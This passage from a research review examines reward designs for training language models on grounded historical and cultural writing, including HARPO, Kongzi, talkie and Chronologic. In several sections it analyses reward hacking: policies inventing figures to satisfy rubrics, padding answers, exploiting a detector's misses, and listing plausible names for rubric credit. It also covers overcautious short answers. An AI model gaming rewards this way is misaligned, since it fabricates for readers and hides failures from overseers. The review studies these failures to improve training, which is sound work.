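| None | 21.4 / 20.6 | 45.9 / 36.4 | 12.6 / 6.4 | 20.8 / 4.6 |
| Grounding only | 41.2 / 51.2 | 33.4 / 16.3 | 9.0 / 1.7 | 10.8 / 1.6 |
| Grounding with proxies | 30.8 / 49.6 | 41.8 / 22.3 | 13.1 / 2.5 | 20.6 / 2.4 |
| Grounding and rubric | 25.8 / 49.9 | 48.0 / 45.7 | 13.5 / 7.5 | 18.0 / 2.8 |
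| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 27.3 / 38.2 | 49.9 / 46.1 | 13.6 / 9.5 | 29.2 / 5.8 |
| Rubric only | 9.7 / 14.9 | 54.6 / 52.8 | 15.9 / 9.2 | 37.6 / 5.6 |

Rewarding only grounding hurt performance on both outside tasks, so the caution the models learned extended beyond factual questions. In early runs, the distilled Llama model's answers became shorter within a few steps, and the team added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

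The rubric-only reward had the opposite problem. Qwen's answers grew from 16 factual sentences to 36, and more than 90% of the answers contained at least one unsupported factual sentence. This is a serious risk for historical writing. If a rubric for an article on a siege requires the number of dead, a policy that hasn't learned the number could earn the point by making one up. A rubric for a poorly documented event should therefore also give credit for stating that the figure is unknown.

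The reward with all three parts was the only one that improved every column for both models. On Qwen, however, it raised the CL-bench score by only one point, and CL-bench uses checklists much like those in the reward. Qwen still failed at writing biographies from memory, with fewer than 1% fully grounded after training with any of the rewards. Wang and colleagues attribute this to what the models know about the people, which the training didn't change.

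The all-or-nothing grounding score also does little to discourage unsupported sentences once an answer is likely to contain one, because any after the first don't lower the score. Suppose a rubric has five required points and the reward is 0.5G + 0.5C, where G is the grounding score and C is the rubric score. Covering another point adds 0.08 to the reward. If the rest of the answer is certain to be fully grounded, adding a sentence to cover that point raises the expected reward only when the sentence has less than a 16% chance of being unsupported. If the rest has only a 20% chance of being fully grounded, that threshold rises to 80%.

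*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this weakness by scoring every unit of the answer. It defines precision as the share of units that are both correct and necessary, and combines this with rubric coverage in a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, the formula would be:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Requiring each unit to be necessary penalizes padding. Adding six true claims about Bristol to the sentence about Hale raised its ordinary factual precision from 0.5 to 0.8. If a judge considers those six claims unnecessary, only two of the ten count and precision falls to 0.2. The score then depends on the judge's view of what is necessary, which can be hard to decide when a historian wants to explain the background.

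### Sums and gates

Suppose a policy writes three answers to the same question. Answer A is fluent, but only half its claims have support. Answer B is plain and fully supported. Answer C is a refusal, which contains no unsupported claims but isn't much of an answer. Their scores are:

- A: writing 0.9, grounding 0.5
- B: writing 0.6, grounding 1.0
- C: writing 0.2, grounding 1.0

Grounding alone can't separate B from C. A weighted sum gives writing a weight w and grounding the rest:

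reward = w × writing + (1 − w) × grounding

A then gets 0.5 + 0.4w and B gets 1 − 0.4w, so A scores higher when w is above 0.625. A gate adds one reward component only if another condition is met. The simplest gate here gives the writing score if grounding is 1, and zero otherwise.

| Rule | A: fluent, half supported | B: plain, fully supported | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding alone | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
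| Sum, w = 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Sum, w = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Sum, w = 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

B scores highest under most of these rules, but GRPO also trains on the other two answers. With equal weights, the half-supported answer gets an advantage of 0, B gets +1.22 and the refusal gets −1.22, so training discourages only the refusal. With the gate, the advantages are −1.07, +1.34 and −0.27 in the same order, so training discourages the half-supported answer most.

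The gate depends on the policy producing answers like B. If the group contains only answers like A and C, the gate reinforces the refusal. If every answer resembles A, they all get 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group, even if some answers contain far more fabrication than others. A sum would still give the better grounded answers higher rewards if all were equally well written.

### HARPO: paying for style only when nothing is flagged

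Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, built a gate that still distinguishes between bad answers. Their detector, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, marks the parts of an answer that the supplied documents don't support. It also compares the writing with that of a reference answer. The reward is:

reward = 1 + writing, if the detector marks nothing

reward = −(length of marked text / length of answer), otherwise

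With the writing scores from the example, B would get 1.6 and C would get 1.2. If the detector marked half of A's text, A would get −0.5. If it marked only a tenth of the text, A would get −0.1, so the policy is rewarded for reducing the marked share even before it can produce an answer with no marked text.

HARPO also changes the mix of prompts during training. The share for creative writing falls gradually from about 95% to 5%, and prompts that test faithfulness replace them. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The two hallucination rates come from the detector, and the last two columns are scores on creative-writing and general prompts from Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares answers.

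| Training reward | Summaries with hallucination | Question answers with hallucination | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Hallucination only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Average of the two | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

Rewarding only the writing more than tripled the share of summaries with hallucinations. The reweighting formula predicts this kind of increase when invented material scores well. The answers also kept getting longer during training, whereas the policy trained only to avoid hallucinations soon settled on short, cautious ones. HARPO avoided both extremes. Compared with the simple average, it produced fewer summaries with hallucinations and did much better on general prompts, but it was slightly worse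 on the other two measures.

This result may not be due to the gate. When Yu and colleagues kept the gate but mixed the two kinds of prompt in fixed proportions, 4.09% of summaries contained hallucinations and the creative-writing score was 23.65%, both worse than with the simple average. When they reversed the gradual change in the mix, so that creative writing came last, 9.64% of summaries contained hallucinations, more than before training. The order of the prompts therefore mattered a great deal, and Yu and colleagues say their comparison with the average reflects the complete HARPO setup. They ran each experiment only once.

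#### When the detector is wrong

Yu and colleagues warn that the gate does not guarantee truthful answers. If the detector misses a hallucination, the answer still earns its writing reward, and if the detector wrongly flags a faithful sentence as a hallucination, a good answer loses that reward.

On human-labeled test data, the detector missed 39% of the summaries that contained hallucinations. At that miss rate, answer A would earn 0.9 in 39% of cases and 0 in the rest with the simple gate, an average of 0.35. That is less than B's 0.6 but more than the refusal's 0.2, so a policy that couldn't write B would earn more by writing fluent, half-supported text than by refusing. Refusing would earn more only if the detector missed fewer than 22% of such answers.

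The same detector measured the hallucination rates in the table, so HARPO's 1.08% excludes any problems the detector missed. Training may have made those problems more common.

#### Which policies can use a gate

*LongTraceRL* (2026) offers a more direct comparison on a different task, answering questions about long documents. It adds a reward for meeting a rubric only if the final answer is correct. Giving the rubric reward to every answer lowered the average test score from 59.0 to 57.1, with drops of about five points on two tests that require more reasoning. Without the correctness condition, the policy did worse on both the rubric and the final answers during training, but its combined reward was higher because wrong answers could receive rubric points. The change encouraged the policy to list plausible names from the documents instead of solving the question.

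*From Refuse to Richness* draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Wang and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing gates suppress useful content, and they recommend a soft sum instead. But their main results don't test this directly, because they don't include a gated rubric reward. The grounding-only reward has nothing to gate, and the reward with proxies is a sum. The results do show that a heavily weighted all-or-nothing grounding score makes answers thinner.

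The starting models' performance also helps explain why the two teams disagree. Before training, Yu and colleagues' detector found hallucinations in only 7% of Qwen3-4B's summaries, so the gate would have given the writing reward in most cases. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same model produced a fully grounded answer only 21% of the time, and a gate would have withheld the writing or rubric reward from the other 79%. A gate is therefore better suited to summarizing supplied documents than to writing from memory about obscure subjects. When the model writes from memory about such subjects, scoring each claim gives the policy more to learn from, at least until fully supported answers become common.

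### When an easy component takes over

A weighted sum has another problem, which is that the easiest component to improve can account for most of the gain. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, found this in code generation, where tests can measure correctness directly. They trained two diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Their rewards included:

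- format, which is 1 if a program can extract code from the output
- syntax, which is 1 if the code follows the grammar of the programming language
- static checking, a score for likely defects that doesn't require running the code
- similarity to a reference solution
- the share of tests that the code passes

When Ouyang and colleagues added these rewards together, the format and syntax scores rose quickly and then leveled off near their maximum. The total reward rose with each added component, which on its own would have looked as if the model was learning to program, but the test score stayed low and noisy. They call this reward dominance.

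The effect on the finished models was mixed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three test sets. A problem counted as solved only if all three attempts passed every test.

| Reward | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Tests and format | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Tests, format and syntax | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| All five | 9.9 | 11.1 |

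Adding easy reward components hurt DiffuCoder but helped Dream-Coder. Ouyang and colleagues think the extra components interfere when the tests already provide a useful signal, but help when the model almost never passes them. They used a single random seed, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

In GRPO, a component's influence depends on its weight and on how much it varies between answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers have grounding scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the first two have the required headings. If correct headings earn 1 point, the totals are 1.5, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.9, so training reinforces the two least grounded answers. Once every answer has the headings, only grounding separates their rewards, but by then the policy may have learned other habits from the answers that were reinforced.

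In historical writing, fluency and format are likely to be easy to improve, because a model can learn an encyclopedic tone much faster than it can learn which sources support a claim. In the dual-fact experiment, for example, the format score rose by about 0.6 during training and the preference score by 0.7, while truthfulness rose by only 0.1 from a high starting point. If these values are unweighted, format added about 0.6 to the total reward, more than all the factual scores together. Preference would have added 0.07 and truthfulness 0.05, although truthfulness had five times the weight of preference.

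Detail has no natural maximum, unlike format, so it can keep influencing training. This may be why Chen and colleagues' win rate fell below 50% when they raised the weight on detail to 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues suggest putting the components on a common scale, adjusting their weights or using gates. Developers need to track each component separately whichever method they use, because a rising total can hide a grounding score that has stopped improving.

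## Rewards for historical text

Most of the rewards described so far compare an answer with something else, such as a reference answer, a retrieved page or a checklist. These comparisons are less reliable for historical text because records may be missing, sources may disagree, and a statement that is true today may be wrong for the period a model is writing about. Even so, two teams have trained history models with rewards, one on ancient Chinese history and the other on China's intangible cultural heritage, which includes crafts, performing arts and customs.

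### What makes history hard to score

Many people and places appear in only a few documents. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including GPT-5.4, had memorized 16 books that contained fictional or very obscure names. They removed 60 of the names from 100-word passages and asked the models to fill them in. The models recovered none in 240 attempts. This result also matters for writing from memory, because a policy asked to name such a person can only abstain or guess, and a verifier may find no document to check the guess against.

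The same person can also appear under different names. Liu Shan, a Chinese ruler of the third century, is often called A'dou, his childhood name. A program that treats the two names as different people will mark a correct answer wrong.

Genuine sources can contradict each other. *Chronologic* includes a question about how important the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, credited Indians and noted that the Hindu College was older than Macaulay's minute on education. An 1882 report by the colonial government credited Macaulay's advocacy with settling the matter. A verifier given only one of these documents would accept only that document's account.

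The correct answer can also depend on the date. Another question asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the viewpoint of a radio handbook published in 1924. Compact size is a true answer today, but these antennas didn't exist until the 1940s, so the correct response is that there isn't enough information. A verifier that checked answers against a modern encyclopedia would wrongly reward "compact size".

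Modernizing the language of a historical text can change its claims. In an 1888 medical textbook, the ventricular stroke is "the real cause" of blood flow, while in a present-day model's output, the heart's contraction and relaxation are "the primary driver". Underwood and colleagues point out that only the first phrase implies a single cause. A reward for plain modern prose would favor the second phrase despite this difference in meaning.

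### Kongzi: matching a graph of facts

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kongzi*, trained two models on ancient Chinese history, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They first continued pretraining Qwen2.5 on about 200 million tokens of historical text, including the Twenty-Four Histories, the official dynastic histories. They then used supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, many of them questions and answers that a language model had written in classical and modern Chinese. Next, they trained the models on 1,000 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, and then with GRPO on 3,000 items.

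The factual part of the reward uses a knowledge graph, a network in which each link connects two entities through a relation, such as "Hale, born in, Bristol". A program extracts the people, places, dates and relations from the model's output and compares the resulting graph with a reference graph that experts have checked:

factual reward = cos( f(output graph), f(reference graph) )

Here f turns a graph into a vector. The full reward is:

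reward = w₁ × factual + w₂ × logic + w₃ × format + w₄ × repetition

The four weights add up to 1, but Yang and colleagues don't give the values or explain how they score logic. The format score is 1 if the output has the required markers and 0 if it doesn't. The repetition term is a penalty that grows with the share of repeated phrases.

Because the graph includes relations, it can in principle distinguish winning the Battle of Waterloo from losing it, which CorVer's word counts can't. To see what else the formula rewards, suppose the reference graph for Thomas Hale, the imaginary surveyor, has three links: his birth in Bristol, his birth in 1821 and his survey of the Severn. Suppose also that f lists the links in a graph. The cosine is then the number of shared links divided by the square root of (links in the output × links in the reference).

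| Output | Factual reward |
|---|---|
| All three facts | 1.00 |
| All three facts and an invented medal | 0.87 |
| All three facts and a true one missing from the graph | 0.87 |
| Birthplace and survey, no year | 0.82 |
| Birthplace and survey, with 1812 as the year | 0.67 |

The wrong year lowers the score considerably, which is an improvement on ROUGE-L. But inventing the medal lowers the score as much as stating a true fact that the graph lacks, and leaving out the year lowers it more than inventing the medal. The reward also favors guessing the year whenever the policy has more than about a 45% chance of being right. A real graph embedding would give different numbers. For instance, it might place 1812 and 1821 close together, which would weaken the penalty for confusing them. Yang and colleagues don't specify which embedding they used.

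The paper also describes rewarding each correct entity and penalizing each missing or distorted one, but the published formula gives one score for the whole output, so it wouldn't show which link is false.

#### What improved after the reward stage

The main test had 300 questions, and three language models rated the answers. The table shows their ratings for historical accuracy, out of 100, before and after the reward stage.

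| Judge | Kongzi-0.5B | Kongzi-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 → 53.3 | 51.0 → 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 54.6 → 61.1 | 68.4 → 80.5 |
| Qwen-Max | 32.1 → 39.8 | 46.6 → 56.4 |

Both models improved according to all three judges. On the Chinese-history part of CMMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the small model's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 71.2% and the larger one's from 87.6% to 90.4%. The original seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had already scored 87.3% when given a few examples, so most of the larger model's gain on this exam came in the reward stage. DeepSeek-R1 still scored higher, at 92.9%.

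These results don't isolate the effect of the factual reward, because Yang and colleagues didn't train a version without it, and the logic, format and repetition terms changed the models at the same time. Ratings for logical reasoning also rose, by 5 to 11 points, so the improvement wasn't specific to facts. The judges' ratings of the final larger model ranged from 56.4 to 80.5, which suggests they applied very different standards.

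The team also didn't count fabrications, and it acknowledges that better ratings don't mean the text is free of hallucinations. Kongzi-7B received 72.1% support in a separate assessment by 12 volunteers, but the paper doesn't include the individual votes or explain how the team combined them.

Two published examples show the difficulty. One question asks why Zhu Yuanzhang, the founder of the Ming dynasty, killed Zhang Liang, a statesman who lived about 1,500 years before him. Kongzi rejected the premise, but so did DeepSeek and QwQ, another reasoning model. Another question asks which general personally pursued the warrior Zhao Yun at the Battle of Changban in 208. According to one printed answer, the histories name the commander of the pursuing cavalry but nobody who chased Zhao Yun himself, and Zhao Yun's fight with the general Zhang He comes from the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*.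 DeepSeek named a different general, Wen Ping, also citing the novel. If the reference graph held a single name, a careful explanation of this gap in the histories would count as an incomplete match.

### A heritage model rewarded for words and keywords

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Bidirectional Chains of Thought and Reward Mechanisms*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model called ICH-Qwen to answer questions about intangible heritage. They had already trained it on news, policy documents and academic literature from the field. For the new method, they used a larger Qwen model to expand 12,000 question-and-answer pairs and checked the results by hand.

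Each expanded example has four parts, in order: forward reasoning, a reverse question, reverse reasoning and the final answer. For the question of when shadow play originated, the forward reasoning leads from the evidence to the Western Han Dynasty. Given that answer, the reverse question is what makes the Western Han the period of origin, and the reverse reasoning answers it. The team hoped that reasoning in both directions would bring out knowledge the model already had and help to expose errors.

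The reward compares each part with the expected text, using ROUGE-L (R in the formula):

overlap = 0.2 × R(forward reasoning) + 0.2 × R(reverse question) + 0.2 × R(reverse reasoning) + 0.4 × R(final answer)

keywords = 0.25 × number of matched keywords, up to 1.5

reward = λ₁ × format + λ₂ × overlap + λ₃ × keywords

Liu, Zhao and colleagues don't give the three weights. One logged answer with five keywords and an overlap of 0.51 had a total of 2.751, close to what equal weights would produce with 1 point for format.

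The team says reasoning that leads to the Song Dynasty earns no reward, but the formulas contain no such rule. With equal weights, changing "Western" to "Eastern" in the eight-word final answer from the earlier ROUGE-L example would lower the overlap reward by 0.05 and the keyword reward by 0.25, a total loss of 0.30 out of a possible 3.5. Matching one more keyword elsewhere would recover most of that loss. An answer with the wrong dynasty would still earn points for "Emperor Wu" and "light projection".

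In one example from the training logs, the model gave eight answers to a question about the history of Tianfuhao, a Beijing shop known for its soy-braised meat. One answer, which scored 2.751, said the shop was founded at Xidan in the third year of the Qianlong emperor's reign. Another, which scored 1.793, said it was founded at Qianmen in the fifty-ninth year. Calculated from the eight published scores, their GRPO advantages would be +2.02 and −0.08. The first answer scored well above the second, but if the first is right, training hardly discouraged an answer that was wrong by 56 years.

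#### What the ablation found

The team tested the model on 101 questions and removed the reward or the reasoning data in turn:

| Training | Accuracy | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.5% | 8.10 | 20.88 |
| Reward only | 43.6% | 6.57 | 20.75 |
| Reasoning data only | 54.5% | 9.21 | 21.50 |
| Both | 65.4% | 12.73 | 26.73 |

With both the reasoning data and the reward, the model answered 66 questions correctly, compared with 59 for DeepSeek-R1. Adding the reward to the reasoning data led to 11 more correct answers, which is encouraging but uncertain on such a small test. The reward alone led to two fewer correct answers than the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

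The reward alone didn't raise ROUGE-L, which is more surprising because ROUGE-L was part of the reward. Liu, Zhao and colleagues think that without the reasoning steps the model had too little variety to learn from. Whatever the cause, the result is weak evidence about how this reward alone affects a history model.

The method also beat the best alternative by 2.5 to 3.9 points on question sets about finance, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. The team tried using a language model to assign the reward, but found the model's criteria too vague. The team acknowledges that its current reward works best for questions with one clear answer.

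Like Yang and colleagues, the heritage team didn't measure fabrication directly. An accuracy score measures whether an answer is correct, not how many unsupported details surround it. The two systems also differ in their data, tests and training, so the results can't show whether a graph reward works better than word overlap. The most direct way to compare surface, grounding and cultural rewards would be to train the same model on the same historical corpus with each one, but no study discussed here did this.

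### talkie: a model from 1930 with a judge from 2026

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Unlike most current models, talkie was supposed to have no modern accounts of the past in its training data.

Some later knowledge still reached talkie through its training text, before any reward was applied. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface added in 1960. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed. It dated two of them, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act, to 1935, although both passed in 1933.

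To turn talkie into a conversation partner, its developers first fine-tuned it on questions and answers extracted from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books, because existing chat data would have brought in modern knowledge and manners. They then trained it with online DPO, using a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers to new prompts that asked it to summarize documents, provide information and continue conversations. Finally, they used supervised fine-tuning on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

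The judge's rating of talkie for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during the DPO stage. The developers don't report a rating for historical accuracy or a count of fabrications. They accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behavior anachronistic. An earlier seven-billion-parameter version, they say, was "speaking in listicles" after this training. They hope to replace Claude with their own vintage models as judges. That might remove the modern habits, but a judge with the same gaps in knowledge as talkie would be no better at catching invented facts.

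### Period style and period knowledge

*Chronologic* has 866 questions drawn from 187 texts. Each question specifies a setting, such as that of an American fashion writer in the 1870s. Underwood and colleagues score content and style separately. To score content, a Claude model compares each answer with a genuine passage from the period and, on harder questions, with several weaker alternatives.

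Two smaller models score the style. The first estimates when a passage was written, and the date fidelity score measures how closely its errors match those it makes on genuine passages of the same date and length. The second estimates whether a person or a language model wrote the passage, which gives the authenticity score. Higher values are better in every column of the table.

| Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Authenticity |
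|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie before tuning | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 32.6 |
| talkie after tuning | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of a model gaining period style without gaining knowledge. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned it on 340 examples based on books from the period. Its authenticity score rose from 11.9 to 88.4 and its date fidelity became nearly perfect, but it got much worse at supplying missing clauses and sentences. Its knowledge score also fell slightly, though within the margin of error. This was supervised fine-tuning, not reward training, but it shows that a model can acquire a convincing period voice from a few hundred examples. Underwood and colleagues advise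 against giving the authenticity score much weight for the same reason. If it were used as a reward, it would probably be easy to raise without improving the historical content.

Tuning made talkie better at writing for a requested date, even though its judge was a modern model. Its prose sounded about 30 years too late on average before tuning and about 13 years afterwards. Part of this improvement probably comes from following the instruction to write for a particular year. On a knowledge test scored by which of several answers the model gives the highest probability, talkie fell from 44.0% to 25.1%. Tuning may have made the bare wording of reference books less probable without removing the facts. These comparisons cover all of talkie's tuning, so they don't show what the Claude judge contributed.

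In another experiment, the team gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong settings. Its score for writing in context fell from 68.0 to 54.3, but date fidelity fell only from 94.2 to 91.0, so a passage can sound right for its decade and still express the wrong person's view.

GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved the knowledge questions and the dating of style, but it still writes pastiche. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate whatever seems old-fashioned, with misplaced "thees" and "thous" in dialogue and overly pious women. A reward that counted period features would encourage this exaggeration.

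Reasoning models may offer a better way to judge period writing. When they had to choose between a genuine passage and their own weak answer, they picked the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time, so they could often recognize a fault they had failed to avoid. But readers disagree about period fit. When two people compared the same pair of answers, they agreed only two-thirds of the time, partly because the team had chosen many close pairs. A reward model trained on such judgments would have noisy labels.

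### Scholars who mistook Victorian prose for machine text

Experts can also misjudge style in genuine documents. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on texts from 1800 to 1875, then showed two English scholars 20 paragraphs, half of them genuine and half written by the model. The genuine paragraphs ranged from Dickens and Trollope to parliamentary reports.

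The scholars mistook genuine paragraphs for machine text in nine of 20 readings (45%), though the paper's abstract gives about 40% for each scholar. One scholar recognized every generated paragraph but also suspected much of the genuine prose. The other accepted 40% of the generated paragraphs as human. Together, they were right in 67.5% of their 40 judgments.

One of them rejected a passage by Trollope as a bad imitation of a familiar rhythm. The other rejected one by Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like a phrase from the age of Amazon, although people already used it in the nineteenth century. He also accepted a generated paragraph about life in a country parish because it was so boring.

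That paragraph cites a treatise on agriculture by a Dr. D'Arblay and quotes a Member of Parliament called James Smith. Grigorian and Yaghoobian don't report whether the book or the quotation exists. The scholar only had to judge who had written the paragraph, so he had no reason to check. A reward for a convincing Victorian voice wouldn't check these things either, so a paragraph that cites an invented book could receive the full reward.

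The study had only two readers and 20 paragraphs, too few to establish how often historians make such mistakes. The readers also knew that some of the text was machine-generated, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be in an archive. The study does show that text can sound authentic to people who know the period well without being authentic. Testing its wider claim, that generated text has unsettled how scholars judge real documents, would require a comparison with readers who didn't expect any machine-generated text.

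### Why an archive isn't the same as the truth

If style can't establish that a text is accurate, a reward can check the text against documents, but archives record what certain people chose to write down and others chose to keep. In Grigorian and Yaghoobian's corpus, parliamentary and legal papers make up 37% of the documents, and masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one. India appears almost as often as France, mainly as a place to govern, trade with or convert. For a grounding reward, this collection would provide plenty of support for what officials wrote about India, but probably much less for what Indians thought of the officials.

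Giving a model sources from other countries changes its answers to historical questions, and common measures can miss the change. In *Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research*, Mahadeshwar, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) collected English, French and Dutch documents about Napoleon and put ten questions to three Qwen3 models. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model receives documents from a search before it answers. Without the documents, the models' answers showed a "flattened" perspective across the languages. Adding the documents made the perspectives more diverse, in ways that differed by language.

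ROUGE-L and BERTScore suggested that the answers still meant much the same. The team found the shifts by analyzing semantic frames, the kinds of situation that words describe. For example, "Napoleon liberated the city in 1806" and "Napoleon occupied the city in 1806" have a ROUGE-L of 0.83 but describe opposite experiences. If a French source supports the first and a Dutch source the second, both can receive the full citation reward. The same could happen with two dates for the Great Fire of London.

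#### An audit of contested events

Some historical records are deliberately misleading. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistoricalMisinfo, a set of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. Each event has a factual account and a documented revisionist account promoted by a government or political movement. For the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, the factual account is that a waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. The revisionist account comes from Soviet officials, who stayed silent or called it a small industrial accident and dismissed reports of radiation as rumors. A model given only those official statements could repeat them faithfully and still mislead readers.

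The team turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including direct questions, textbook chapters and museum labels. Three language models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account. A second set of prompts explicitly asked for the revisionist version. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judges did not consider closer to the factual account. The last two columns show two of the judges' individual ratings for the second set.

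| Model | Neutral prompts | Revisionist prompts | GPT-5-nano alone | Gemma alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% | 71.7% | 89.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 91.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 85.3% |

The high figures for revisionist prompts mostly measure compliance, since a model that writes one side of a debate on request may still be able to give an accurate account of the events. But the figures also show a danger for any reward based on user satisfaction, because users who want the revisionist version will be happier when they get it. As with reward models that favor a user's wrong suggestion, training could make the policy more likely to write that version.

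The two judges also disagreed about which models were safest. GPT-5-nano rated GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini the best on the revisionist prompts, while Gemma rated them the worst. If one of these judges supplied a reward, the choice of judge could determine which answers training reinforced. The judges agreed much more on how the models ranked on neutral prompts, though their percentages still differed.

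Ortu and colleagues compiled the accounts without professional historians and don't treat them as definitive. Seven countries supply 84% of the events. The scale also counts "false balance", or treating the factual and revisionist accounts as equally valid, as a departure from the facts. That is reasonable for denial of a documented massacre, but the same rule would penalize an honest summary of a real scholarly dispute. People who know the field therefore have to judge which disputes are still open before a reward is applied to contested history.

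### Invention as a historical method

Grounding rewards generally penalize unsupported detail, but some historians and literary scholars see a use for it where the archive is nearly empty. The scholar Saidiya Hartman named one such practice critical fabulation in her essay *Venus in Two Acts* (2008). She wrote about captive girls on slave ships, for whom the records preserve little beyond the violence done to them. She imagined what might have happened while making the limits of the archive clear. If writers could use only documented details, these girls would appear only as their captors described them.

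Grigorian and Yaghoobian make a related argument for language models. They value their Victorian model's hallucinations because the model has no modern knowledge to draw on. When they prompted it about a computer, it described an enlarged and diseased lung. They explain this as a path from computing to statistics, then mortality statistics, then illness, and see the path as a clue to how Victorian writing connected these subjects.

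That reading is imaginative but hard to test. Medical texts make up 7% of the corpus, and a small model given an unfamiliar word may simply continue in a medical style. The team doesn't show that the model followed the proposed path, or that it would give similar answers to repeated or reworded prompts. The team's measurements of word associations are stronger evidence about the corpus. For example, "progress" lies near "empire" and "dominion" in the Victorian model, but near "improvement" and "machine" in a modern one. A historian could use such associations to find questions to investigate in the documents.

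The case for labelled invention doesn't depend on that example. Yang and colleagues also tested Kongzi on counterfactual questions about what might have happened, and they say that readers should distinguish such answers from statements about recorded events. A reward could check whether the model makes this distinction. Suppose it pays 1 for a supported statement, −1 for an unsupported statement presented as fact, and c for a statement labelled as conjecture. If the policy has a probability q of being right, presenting a statement as fact earns on average:

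q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Let c be the reward for labelled invention and q the probability that a claim is correct. When c is 0, labelling the claim as conjecture has a higher expected reward than asserting it if q is below 0.5. When c is 0.5, that threshold rises to 0.75. If c is close to 1, the policy will gain by labelling almost everything as conjecture, including dates it can state correctly. The reward for labelled invention therefore has to stay low, or apply only when the user has asked for imagined material.

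The fiction label also has to stay with the text. In Ortu and colleagues' main illustration, a model asked for a museum label on the Soviet industrial accident of 1957 replaced the Kyshtym explosion with a dam breach that swept away villages and killed hundreds, and supplied an exact date and the name of a river. Museum visitors would take the flood as fact, though it would mislead nobody in a story marked as fiction.

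## Rewards that include cultural context

Writing about the past also means describing customs, such as how people in a town exchanged gifts or mourned their dead. Several teams have built rewards for handling culture well, but they use "cultural" to mean three different things. The first is knowledge of a culture's facts, such as its festivals and institutions. The second is conformity to its norms, where an answer recommends behavior that would be acceptable in that culture. The third is native-like language, which reads as though a local wrote it.

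Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, describe a farewell gift at a German workplace, where the custom is to open a present on receiving it. Suppose the person leaving asks what to do with the gift, and a model gives one of these answers:

| What the model writes | Correct about the culture | Follows the norm | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank everyone warmly and open it later at home. | makes no claim | no | yes |
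| Germans usually open a present when they get it, but keep yours for later. | yes | no | yes |
| Open present now before everybody and say to them thanks. | makes no claim | yes | no |
| Open it now in front of everyone, as German law has required since 1880. | no, the law is invented | yes | yes |

The last answer matters most for factual writing, because a reward for conformity or natural language could give it the maximum score despite the invented law.

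### Native-like language without local facts

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) divide native-like quality into fluency, tone, localized tone (local expressions and cultural sensitivity) and localized factuality (correct facts about the place). They collected human ratings of answers in 47 language varieties and tested how well language models could predict the ratings.

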